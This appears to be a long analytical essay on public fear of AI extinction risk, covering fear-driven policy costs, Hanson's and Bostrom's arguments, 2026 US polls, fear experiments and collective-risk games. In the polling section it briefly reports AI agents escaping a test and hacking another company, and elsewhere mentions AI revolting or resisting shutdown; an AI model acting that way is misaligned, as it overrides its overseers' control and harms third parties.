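Some evidence suggests that most people don't ignore the probability of extinction the way they ignore the probability of an electric shock. The Americans whom Coleman and colleagues surveyed would typically put preventing extinction first only if its probability reached 30%. But they were answering calmly about something most of them find abstract, and they might answer differently a week after a disaster.

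### What fear has cost

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2006) compared fatal crashes over the next twelve months with those in earlier years, and estimated that about 1,500 people died on the road because they were avoiding planes. That is about six times the number of passengers and crew killed on the four hijacked flights. The estimate is rough, since crashes vary from year to year and some people may have driven to avoid the new airport queues rather than out of fear.

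Japan shut down its nuclear reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and burned more fossil fuel instead, which raised electricity prices by as much as 38% in some regions. Prices rose most in the regions that had relied most on nuclear power. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) used these differences to estimate how much the higher prices reduced electricity use and increased deaths in very cold weather. They attributed at least 1,280 deaths in Japan's 21 largest cities between 2011 and 2014 to the higher prices. By comparison, one projection puts the eventual deaths from Fukushima's radiation at about 130.

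This comparison is a little unfair to the officials who closed the reactors, because they were trying to prevent the next accident. We should compare the 1,280 deaths with the number a second accident would have caused, multiplied by the probability of that accident. But the 1,280 excludes most of Japan's population and any deaths from the extra air pollution, so the closures may still have caused more deaths than they prevented.

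The United States had a similar experience after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, which released too little radiation to cause any detectable increase in cancer. As Reason's *Fear Itself* (2011) reports, Sunstein and Zeckhauser think the country overreacted when it stopped building new nuclear plants for 30 years, because the coal plants it built instead caused many more health problems than nuclear plants probably would have. (Reactors were also expensive, so fear doesn't deserve all the blame.)

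In each case, people avoided a danger that frightened them and turned to a more familiar one that probably killed more people. They could have learned this at the time from decades of safety records for planes, cars and power stations, but superintelligence has no such record. These cases show that frightened people can overlook the harm of avoiding something, but we can't infer from them whether avoiding superintelligence would do more harm than building it.

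### Fear of a changed future

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that what people call fear of AI is mostly fear of the future. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), he starts from the claims that human cultures can differ enormously, that they have changed at roughly the same pace as technology and the economy, and that this pace will probably increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If these are true, our descendants will soon have values very unlike ours, even if nobody builds a superintelligence. Some of those descendants may arrive while we are still alive, and they will be more powerful than we are.

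Hanson compares this with the story that worries people most, in which a single AI rapidly improves itself, takes over and kills everyone. He sees three main differences. The AI comes from "metal and math" instead of sex and parenting, which he doubts can matter so much. The change happens much faster, which he finds implausible. And a single AI would be less likely than a whole society to respect the property of humans it no longer needed. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he adds that AIs would be our descendants, not alien invaders, so an instinct to fight them would be an evolutionary mistake.

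Hanson thinks most people would have voted against most of the changes that created the modern world if they had foreseen them, and that progress survived because they didn't foresee them. He believes the public got an unusually clear view of a nuclear-powered future fifty years ago and, in effect, voted against it. Chatbots have now given people a clear view of a future full of AI, and he thinks they may vote to stop that too, and then each big change after it, until progress ends.

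He also thinks fear could provoke the conflict it is meant to prevent. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he argues that people have usually done better by trading with strangers than by trying to control or destroy them. AIs that resented being owned might revolt, and he says the main danger is that we might be too frightened to free them. He expects companies and their customers to suffer most of the damage from ordinary AI failures, which gives them good reason to test for bad behavior. Where outsiders could suffer more, he would extend liability and perhaps require insurance. But liability is weakest against extinction, the outcome that frightens people most.

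Hanson's comparison can also support the opposite conclusion. He admits it is "far from assured" that powerful human descendants would let older humans retire in peace. Someone who accepted his three claims could therefore worry about both future humans and AI, rather than neither. One of his readers replied that he and his friends welcome new technology in general, but fear superhuman AI because humans have wiped out many less intelligent species. Another said "all humans die" seems like an important difference between the two scenarios.

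Hanson complained that his critics assumed human descendants would share more of our values but couldn't explain why. One possible explanation is that they would have human bodies, so even people with the strangest values would still need air, food and a tolerable climate. That would give them a selfish reason to keep the Earth habitable, which a machine might not have. His point about evolution is also weak, because we have no obligation to want whatever natural selection favours.

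### Where a fear comes from

Other critics try to explain the fear away. Quillette's *Irrational AI-nxiety*, by a psychologist, suggests that natural selection favoured prehistoric people who became wary at the sight of footprints or an abandoned camp, because they often had reason to fear strangers. This wariness supposedly still makes us imagine that aliens and ghosts want to hurt us, and makes us fear a powerful AI.

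*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract arguments about AI from eight years of the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview show, and found similar explanations. Two guests said that a century of fiction about robot takeovers had taught people to expect one. One said that talk of existential risk reflects the anxiety of prominent male scientists, who are used to being the smartest person around and feel that AI threatens their status. Another four warned that fear of doom leads to harmful restrictions or distracts from more concrete problems.

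Guests who worry about AI explained their opponents' views in much the same way. Six of them blamed complacency and denial, arguing, for instance, that people feel safe because no catastrophe has happened yet, or that researchers avoid thinking about risks that unsettle them.

Both sides risk committing the genetic fallacy, treating an explanation of why someone holds a belief as proof that the belief is false. If a man with a phobia of snakes says there is one in the grass, his phobia is a good reason not to take his word for it, but it doesn't show that there is no snake. Someone still has to look. If films taught the public to fear AI, the public's fear is weak evidence that AI is dangerous. But the films have no bearing on whether almost any goal would give a system reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off.

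The psychologist argues more convincingly that aggression won't appear in a machine by accident, because it is a complicated mechanism that took evolution a very long time to build. On this view, we can design AI to serve us, as we bred dogs to do. This is a reasonable answer to people who expect AI to hate us or enjoy conquest. It doesn't answer those who expect AI to take resources we need because they are useful for its goals, since that requires no hostility.

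Koçak and colleagues also compared more than 7,000 pairs of conflicting arguments about existential risk to see where each pair first diverged. About two-thirds of these disagreements were about what causes what or what will happen, and only 11% were about values. People might be able to settle many of these disagreements with evidence, whatever first made them afraid or complacent. However, the study covers only the reasons guests gave, which may not be their real ones.

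### Fear of the technology and fear of a rival

Fear of AI can lead to opposite policies, depending on what people fear. Those who fear the technology want to slow it down, while those who fear that an enemy or competitor will get it first want to speed it up, or to give their own government enough power to win.

In the late 1950s, many Americans feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. By 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a few long-range missiles, fewer than the United States had. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Probability neglect may apply here too, because a general who vividly imagines defeat may not consider how likely it is.

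The two-player game from the discussion of rivalry shows how the two fears work against each other. Winning is worth 1 and a disaster 0. The table shows how dangerous haste must be for a player to have no reason to rush when her rival is careful.

| Value of losing to the rival | Chance of disaster from haste needed for care |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 (half as good as winning) | 25% |
| 0 (as bad as a disaster) | 47% |
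| −0.5 (worse than a disaster) | 72% |

If a warning about AI convinces both players that haste carries a 40% risk of disaster, they can agree to be careful as long as losing is worth 0.5. If a speech about the enemy then convinces them that losing would be as bad as a disaster, a 40% risk is no longer enough for them to agree to be careful.

Telling a president that superintelligence could take over the world may also suggest to him that whoever controls it could rule the world. Swoboda and colleagues cite a claim in a 2023 *Nature* editorial that stories of doom encourage nations to race, and a blog post in which the philosopher David Thorstad argued that a focus on existential risk could worsen global tensions. These claims are plausible, but it is hard to show that warnings caused a race that money and military rivalry would have encouraged anyway.

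Fear of AI can also concentrate power. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have called for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms. Enforcing a ban on research could require governments to watch scientists very closely. Seven of the podcast guests in Koçak and colleagues' study warned that a few organisations or states could use powerful AI to control whole populations, perhaps permanently. A permanent tyranny would be an existential catastrophe in the wider sense, so people who fear one existential risk could create another by trusting a single authority to prevent it.

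### What delay would cost

About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what we wanted might save most of them. For this reason, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

His simplest calculation assumes that people now have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, they would have about 1,400. Let x be the probability that it kills everyone at once. Building it then increases life expectancy if

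(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below 97%.

That figure depends on counting all 1,400 years in full. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. The limit also falls if people care less about the distant future. At the 3% discount rate that Bostrom uses in later models, 40 years of expected life are worth about 18 undiscounted years and 1,400 are worth about 33, so the limit drops to 44%. Bostrom himself says that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately.

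The more practical question is how long to wait for safety research. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% now, and research cuts it by a fifth each year. Bostrom's model treats 40 years of remaining life as a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. Waiting for the first year lowers the risk by 4 percentage points, which outweighs the 2.5% of people who die in the meantime. The fourth year of waiting would lower it by only about 2 points, which is less than 2.5, so the best delay is three years.

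But 62 million deaths are only about 0.75% of the world's population, because most people are young enough to have many years left. At that rate, the best delay in this example is seven or eight years. Bostrom's constant 2.5% therefore overstates the harm of a short delay.

Delay leads to lower incomes as well as more deaths. In the scenario Jones used, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year. If growth would otherwise be 2%, each year of delay makes incomes about 7% lower in every later year. This is a large loss, but people who are still alive can recover from it.

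In Bostrom's more detailed models, safety research goes fastest just after developers have a system capable enough to matter, because they can then study that system directly. He concludes that it would often be best to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using the system widely. This makes sense if one careful person is in charge, but companies racing each other would have to stop when they are closest to winning and have the most reason to fear each other. Bostrom does warn that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

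These calculations count only people alive today. When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he stressed that it leaves out other important factors and doesn't settle which timing would be best overall. If future generations count too, even a very long delay could be worthwhile, as he argued in 2003, because a delay would postpone their good lives, whereas extinction would prevent them.

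### When great caution makes sense

People can reverse a decision to delay superintelligence, but not a decision to build one that kills them, so waiting is more valuable when it is likely to teach them something. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system would kill everyone, and a year of testing would reveal whether it would. Testing would mean losing the 0.75% of people who die that year, but it would remove a 10% risk to everyone else. The year would be wasted if the tests revealed nothing and nobody made the system safer in the meantime.

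A delay can also do irreversible harm, such as the death of a cancer patient whom faster progress might have saved. And a temporary delay can become almost permanent, as the 30 years without new American reactors suggest. A pause therefore needs clear conditions for ending it.

Sunstein accepts that when nobody can assign probabilities, it may be sensible to choose the option whose worst case is least bad. Many people would say we are in this position with superintelligence. But a world without it could also end in extinction, for instance through an engineered pandemic that a safe superintelligence would have prevented. If both options could end in extinction, comparing their worst cases won't tell us which to choose, and we have to guess at probabilities.

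Strong fear can also be justified. American and Soviet leaders were right to be frightened during the Cuban missile crisis, and their fear helped produce the test ban the following year. How frightened people are is poor evidence of whether they are wrong. It is more useful to ask whether they would support a milder policy if the danger turned out to be a hundred times smaller, and whether they have considered the drawbacks of their remedy.

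In Bostrom's model of safety testing, developers repeatedly test a system during a pause, and a riskier system is more likely to fail each test. The best policy is to release the system sooner if it keeps passing and to wait longer if it keeps failing. Bostrom says this helps only if the people in charge let the results change their decision. A frightened government might keep a ban in place after a long series of passes, and a company that feared its rival might release the system after a failure.

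## Does public fear become support for protection?

In September 2026 nearly three-quarters of Americans said they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Fear this widespread could be useful if it leads voters to demand safeguards and accept their drawbacks. But it could also leave people feeling too helpless to act, or lead them to support an AI race because they fear a foreign rival more than AI. Polls can measure what people say they want, but it is harder to find out how much they would give up for it and whether it changes how they vote.

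### What people asked for

Between 13 and 28 September, five polls asked Americans about the pace of AI, a subject that was then widely covered in the news. OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a test and hacked into another company, a researcher at Anthropic had quit over fears of extinction, and the heads of several AI companies had called for a slower pace.

Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico on 13–15 September, as TheBlaze's *Poll* (2026) reports. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports YouGov's survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers Ipsos's four-day survey of 1,277 adults for Reuters, which ended on 20 September. Two more polls came at the end of the month. One is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Labow's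 *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) describes the other, a survey of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September by AP-NORC, a polling centre at the University of Chicago. The CBS poll found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The table gives results from the other four.

| Poll | Question, in brief | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Politico | Should development pause to reduce the risks, or continue? | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
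| Reuters | Would slowing down be a good or a bad thing? | 55% good, 13% bad |
| AP-NORC | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too quickly, 27% about right, 8% too slowly |
| Quinnipiac | What should AI companies do? | 30% stop until someone can evaluate safety, 47% slow down |
| Quinnipiac | Should companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows development? | 86% support, 9% oppose |

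Support for caution therefore ranged from 48% to 86% in about two weeks. Few people can have changed their minds that quickly, so the wording probably explains most of the difference. Public First offered only a pause or continued development, and some of the 48% who chose a pause may have wanted something milder. When Quinnipiac offered slowing down as well, only 30% chose to stop. Almost everyone likes safety standards, and slower development is a drawback only for people who want more AI soon. The polls show more clearly that very few Americans want to speed up development.

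Public First asked the same question in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. It described a pause as the choice for people who thought AI was already good enough, and continuing as the choice for those who expected significant further benefits. Support for a pause ranged from 45.1% to 50.8% across the six countries, with more than 2,000 people surveyed in each, according to the Ukrainian-language news site Irtafax. Support was lowest in Germany and highest in Britain, according to the Romanian broadcaster Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. No more than 40% of people in any country wanted to continue.

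The same poll suggests that fear doesn't always lead to support for a pause. In the United States, 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Those groups total 63%, but only 48% chose a pause, so at least 15% of Americans saw a moderate or greater risk and still didn't choose one. Some of them may have thought the benefits were worth the risk, and others may have doubted that a pause would work.

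It is also hard to tell how afraid people are. Quinnipiac's 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival", which someone could say about a very small risk. When YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* gave people a list of possible causes of human extinction, only 9–16% in each country put AI among the three likeliest, while 53–65% chose nuclear war. These results are compatible, since a person can worry about AI and still think three other causes are likelier. But a politician who saw only the first result would think the public was much more alarmed than one who saw only the second.

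Many people also fear human misuse of AI more than an AI system pursuing its own goals. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% said they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% said autonomous AI agents. Voters who mostly fear criminals and foreign governments might be satisfied with rules about who can use a powerful system, even if nobody could control the system itself.

The polls so far don't fit very well with the reasonable prediction that fear of AI will fade as people experience its benefits. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, quoted by Digi24, makes this prediction. He sees the Politico poll as a classic technology panic and says most people have heard frightening stories about AI but haven't felt its benefits. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters in which people under 30 were three times as likely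 as those over 65 to use AI monthly, and were also more likely to want slower development. AP-NORC also found more concern among the young. Young people may have other reasons to worry, such as finding a first job, but using AI hasn't reassured them yet.

Most Americans wanted slower AI development long before the warnings of 2026. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 72% of 1,001 people polled in July 2023 wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. The poll was conducted for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours caution. About three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans already thought AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. Because polls have asked different questions, we can't say whether support has since risen or fallen. But a large majority had wanted a slowdown for three years without getting a federal law that required one, which suggests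 that support in polls alone puts little pressure on politicians.

### When the question mentions a rival

The CBS poll found that Americans who wanted AI to slow down also wanted their country to develop it faster than China. Quinnipiac found the same among the 1,202 adults it interviewed on 24–27 September. The Korean journalist 최 reports in *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"* that 81% said safety should come before innovation and 69% said it was important to compete with China. These percentages add up to 150, so at least half of the respondents must have given both answers.

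Most people, though, choose safety over the race when a pollster makes them pick one. In the Reuters poll, 73% thought it more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% thought it more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. Nine months earlier, the Fox News poll had offered a similar choice, with China as an example of a rival, and about 80% chose care. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reports another poll by the AI Policy Institute, from June 2024, in which 75% of voters in each party preferred a careful approach over being first.

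These questions make a careful approach sound attractive. Hardly anyone is against developing a technology responsibly, and none of the three stated plainly that being careful might let China win. The AI Policy Institute described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so people who mainly feared China also had a reason to choose it.

Support is weaker when people are asked what they would give up for safety. Public First asked whether people would let their country fall behind in AI for the sake of safety, and 53% in Britain and Canada said yes. That is a modest majority for countries that aren't leading the race and so have less of a lead to lose. In the United States, nearly half of Donald Trump's 2024 voters said the country must not fall behind, even if staying ahead meant taking risks. But Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI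 Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found in April 2026 that most American voters preferred stricter rules, even if the country might lose its lead as a result.

So mentioning a rival seems to reduce support for caution but not eliminate it. We can't measure the reduction by comparing these polls, because they also differ in sample, date and other wording. To measure it, a pollster would have to ask randomly chosen halves of one sample the same question, mentioning the rival to only one half.

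People who want both a slower pace and a lead over China can have both if China slows down too, which is the mutual care that was possible in the two-player game. But if China won't agree to slow down, American leaders can satisfy one wish by ignoring the other. Trump has opposed a slowdown because he thinks it would help China (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026), and he can say that most Americans want to compete.

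### What fear does in experiments

Polls can't easily show what fear causes. In the Politico poll, 72% of Democratic voters and 61% of Republican voters saw at least a moderate risk of extinction, while 58% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans wanted a pause. Fear might explain why more Democrats wanted a pause, but they may also dislike a policy that Trump supports. Experiments avoid this problem by choosing at random whom to frighten.

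Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner showed in *Fear, Anger, and Risk* (2001) that fear and anger, though both unpleasant, affect judgments of risk in opposite ways. In one experiment, they had students describe what made them most afraid or most angry, then asked how likely good and bad events were in their own lives. The angry students were more optimistic. In another study, people chose between a programme that would certainly save 200 of 600 people from a disease and a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving them all. People who were fearful by temperament leaned towards the certain option, and people who were angry by temperament leaned towards the gamble. Lerner and Keltner argue that this is because angry people feel certain and in control, while fearful people feel that anything might happen.

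Lerner and three colleagues tested how anger and fear affected 973 Americans' views on terrorism about two months after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The people they made angry about the attacks gave lower estimates of the risk of terrorism and were keener on punishing enemies. The people they made afraid gave higher estimates and were more interested in precautions and in better relations with Muslim countries.

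If this carries over to AI, a leader who wanted a race would do better to make voters angry at China than afraid of it. Anger at AI companies could also lead people to support the wrong policies. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the companies' leaders, and people who feel this way might enjoy seeing a company fined or taxed while thinking less about whether its next system is safe. This is speculative, because the experiments changed people's moods for only a few minutes, and because the terrorists had deliberately attacked Americans, while an AI accident might leave people with no such enemy unless they blamed the company.

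In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim that fear of extinction makes people care less about the harm AI already does, which Swoboda and colleagues called the Distraction Argument. In three preregistered experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger, about its present harms or about its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. People remained more worried about the present harms whichever headlines they read.

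This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the argument, in which a person has a fixed amount of worry to divide between dangers. Parliaments could still be distracted, because their time for debate is limited and days spent on superintelligence are not available for facial recognition. The experiments also measured concern soon after people had read a few headlines, so they don't show how people react to months of such news.

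Research on health warnings gives some reason to think that fear won't paralyze people. *Appealing to Fear* (Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 papers and found that frightening messages generally changed people's attitudes, intentions and behavior in the desired direction. It found no conditions in which the messages reliably backfired. The effect was about twice as large when the message also told people they could do something about the danger. It was also larger for things people had to do only once, such as getting a test, than for things they had to keep doing.

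But smokers can quit without anyone else's help, while hardly anyone can do much about superintelligence alone. Many also doubt that those who could do something will act. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports a May 2026 poll in which two-thirds expected government policy to fail to ensure appropriate use. AP-NORC found that 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. Ron Theusch, a truck driver quoted in Fortune, compared AI to the killer robots of the *Terminator* films and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

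Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey published by the Future of Life Institute, found a similar gap between hopes and expectations. Just under two-thirds of its 2,000 American respondents supported a pause on superhuman AI, but most expected someone to build it anyway. The institute, which sponsored the survey, campaigns for a prohibition, so the first result should be treated with caution. There is less reason to doubt the second because it does little to help that campaign.

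Climate change is a closer comparison to AI than smoking is, because one person's effort makes so little difference. Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tested eleven kinds of message on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. A gloomy message meant to provoke negative emotions did the most to make people share climate information on social media, but it also made them do less of a tedious task that funded real tree planting. Several of the other messages reduced tree planting as well, so people may have been tired rather than in despair. Still, fear increased the action that, like answering a poll about AI, takes almost no effort, and didn't increase the one that takes some.

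### From worry to votes

Before the summer's incidents, even people who expected AI to cause human extinction rarely treated it as a political priority. *The Argument*, an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. As Jain reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 27% thought that AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of voters did the first without doing the second. From these figures we can work out the rest:

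| | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction from AI likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Not likely, or unsure | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

Among voters who thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, about 7% made it a top issue, compared with about 5% of other voters. The published figures are rounded, so the real gap could be somewhat larger or could disappear. Either way, expecting extinction made very little difference to whether voters prioritized AI, and most who did prioritize it had some other reason.

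This matches what Coleman and colleagues found about extinction in general. Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then move quickly. He compares it to abortion. Polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular, but they didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it.

People rank AI higher when they look further ahead. In a Public First survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, reported by GZERO Media (2026) in June, just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration. But voters usually focus on more immediate problems, so food prices can outweigh a concern about the next five years in every election.

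Public fear may finally have led to action in the elections of November 2026. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres.

But we can't tell from this question how many people were voting about superintelligence. A man whose electricity bill had doubled, a programmer who had lost her job, a woman who feared extinction and an investor who wanted more data centres would all have given the same answer, since they were asked only whether the subject mattered. People were also asked about AI without having to weigh it against anything else. In the earlier poll, where voters could name only two issues, AI got 6%. The summer's events may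 explain some of the rise to 56%, but the change in the question could explain a large part of it.

There is good evidence that opposition to data centres is mostly about something other than fear of AI. In March 2026 Quinnipiac found that 65% of Americans opposed building one in their community. Of those opponents, 72% cited electricity costs and 64% cited water use, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction*. By September opposition had risen to 72%, a larger increase than chance would easily explain, but the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives had hardly changed, despite the hacking and the warnings. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* argues that fear of extinction and opposition to data centres are separate forms of hostility to AI, and these figures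 support that.

Mixed motives aren't necessarily a problem for people who want protection. Many successful movements have united people with different complaints, and a politician who learns that campaigning on AI wins votes may look for further ways to act on it. William Lawrence won a House seat in Michigan after campaigning mainly against local data centres and also calling for a pause in AI development. If voters concerned about electricity elect politicians who also worry about extinction, both those voters and the people who want protection from AI may get what they want.

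But the larger group will probably get what it wants first. Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. Local bans on data centres won't do much about superintelligence either if companies can build in the next county. They could slow AI down if enough places adopted them, but they don't require anyone to test a system before releasing it.

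Politicians also have little reason yet to compete over who would protect people best. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21% trusted the Republicans more. Voters in the Fox News poll wanted caution but split almost evenly over whether the tech industry (28%), state governments (26%) or Congress (24%) should oversee AI. A senator who supports a strict federal law will please most voters by being cautious, but she may disappoint many of them by putting the federal government in charge.

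### What would settle it

Researchers could learn much more by asking the same people the same questions every few months. If a tenth of the public became alarmed after an incident and another tenth lost interest, polls that questioned different people each time would show no change. A panel that followed individuals would show both shifts, and could show whether those who became alarmed later wrote to their representatives, changed their vote or gave up. The Annenberg Public Policy Center made a start with *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which asked a core set of questions in February and March and again in June and July, with about 1,300 American adults each time.

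The questions would have to state what people would give up. One percent of US GDP comes to about $2,300 a year for each household, so a pollster could ask whether people would pay $20, $50 or $190 a month for AI safety, choosing the amount at random for each person. Other versions could say that a two-year pause would delay new cancer treatments by two years. If support for safety dropped from 80% to 20% when people were asked to pay $20 a month, a government that had to raise the money could not rely on most of the support in the 2026 polls.

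Pollsters could test whether fear makes people back a race by telling some respondents that China had agreed to a pause with inspections, others that it had refused, and a third group nothing about China. People who support a pause only in the first case want mutual restraint. Those who reject a pause even when China has agreed to one either want to win or don't think AI is dangerous enough to justify it. A further question about the danger would help distinguish them.

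Votes would be better evidence than polls if the ballot separated the issues. A state could hold a referendum on independent tests for the most powerful models, with no mention of data centres or jobs. Researchers could then compare towns where electricity prices had risen sharply with towns where they hadn't. If support was equally high in both, anger about electricity prices could hardly explain it. Exit pollsters could separate the issues more cheaply by asking individual questions about data centres, jobs and loss of control over AI, then asking which mattered most.

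## Do rivals cooperate when all face the same loss?

A government whose voters want caution still has to decide how to deal with rivals who may not be cautious. In the two-player game from the discussion of rivalry, caution became stable once rushing was dangerous enough to both sides, but the game assumed that players always chose what was best for themselves. Real people might cooperate more, because they can be generous and talk to each other, or less, because they are suspicious and make mistakes.

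Nobody can run an experiment on human extinction, so researchers give players money that they may all lose unless enough of them give up part of it. The game resembles the real problem because everyone gains if the group is protected, but each player would prefer the others to pay. However, losing €40 is far less serious than extinction. A student playing for an hour also doesn't answer to voters or shareholders, and the players know the odds of disaster, which nobody knows for superintelligence.

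Researchers designed many of these games with climate change in mind, and the games also leave out the race between AI companies. A player who pays too little saves money but doesn't beat anyone, whereas an AI company that takes too little care may win the market. The most relevant experiments so far have tested a shared loss or a race, but not both together.

### Paying to prevent a shared loss

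The evolutionary biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues published the original game in 2008. Six students each started with €40 and played ten rounds, putting €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund each round. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept the rest of their money, and the researchers spent the fund on a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it fell short, the players had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance, depending on their group, of losing whatever they had left.

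A fair share was €20 per player. The table shows what each player could expect to take home if everyone paid that share and if nobody paid, and how many of the ten groups at each risk level reached the target.

| Chance of loss if the group falls short | Everyone pays | Nobody pays | Groups that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

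The groups facing a 10% risk didn't make a mistake by failing, because they did better by keeping their money. At 50% there was nothing to choose between the two outcomes on average. Only the groups facing a 90% risk had a clear reason to pay, and half of them failed anyway. (Ten groups are very few, though. If the risk made no difference, a gap as large as the one between five successes and one would still turn up by chance about one time in seven.)

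A group could fail by waiting too long to contribute. Six players could add at most €24 per round, so a group with €40 in the fund after seven rounds could no longer reach €120, even if everyone then paid the maximum. Safety research may have the same problem if it takes years and nobody can speed it up at the end.

Milinski's players could see each other's payments but couldn't discuss them. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) reports a later experiment in which groups did better when players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected to happen. Committed free riders ignored these messages, but the more cooperative players kept paying even when their group had fallen behind.

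Rivals may also start with very different resources. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018) repeated Milinski's 90% version and added one in which players started with between €20 and €60. The players with unequal money didn't share the burden fairly. Companies and countries developing AI are far more unequal, so they might find it hard to agree on what a fair share is.

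### When nobody knows where the danger begins

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested which kind of uncertainty makes cooperation harder. The experiment put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on chips for the group, and another €20 set aside to cover a possible loss. The first ten chips a student bought cost 10 cents each, and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost €15.

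Some groups knew that they needed exactly 150 chips and how much they would lose if they failed. Others knew the number of chips but not the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20. A third set knew the loss but not the number of chips, which could be anything from 100 to 200. The last set knew neither. Before buying chips, all the students proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but the pledges were not binding.

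| What was uncertain | Groups that avoided the loss | Average chips pledged per group | Average chips bought per group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 8 of 10 | 147 | 151 |
| Size of the loss | 10 of 10 | 144 | 156 |
| Chips needed | 0 of 10 | 158 | 77 |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 155 | 80 |

Cooperation collapsed when students were unsure of the threshold, but not when they were unsure only of the size of the loss. Students who didn't know the threshold promised slightly more than the others but then bought about half as much.

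When a group of ten needs 150 chips, a fair share is 15, which costs €6. Suppose nine members each buy 15. The tenth knows the group will fall short without her, so if she buys none, she saves €6 but loses €15. It hardly matters if she is unsure how large the loss will be, since even a €10 loss is more than the €6 she would save.

When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one member's contribution only changes the odds of disaster. Each additional chip in that range lowers them by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to each member. With the usual 5-cent return, the chip is worth 20 cents to each of the ten members, or €2 to the group. An expensive chip costs €1, so the group gains if someone buys it, but it is worth only 20 cents to the buyer.

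If all ten members buy 20 chips each, they are safe and each gets €30. If one member doesn't buy her ten expensive chips, she can expect €38 and the others €28 each. If everyone does the same, the group has only 100 chips, disaster is certain and each member gets €20. At that point, no member gains by buying even her cheap chips, and if everyone stops buying those too, each gets €16.

The students didn't go quite that far. When the threshold was uncertain, about 30% bought nothing, but slightly more bought only the ten cheap chips. AI companies that behaved like these students would pay for inexpensive safety work and skip the part that slows them down. To outsiders this could look like a serious effort, because the companies would be doing some safety work.

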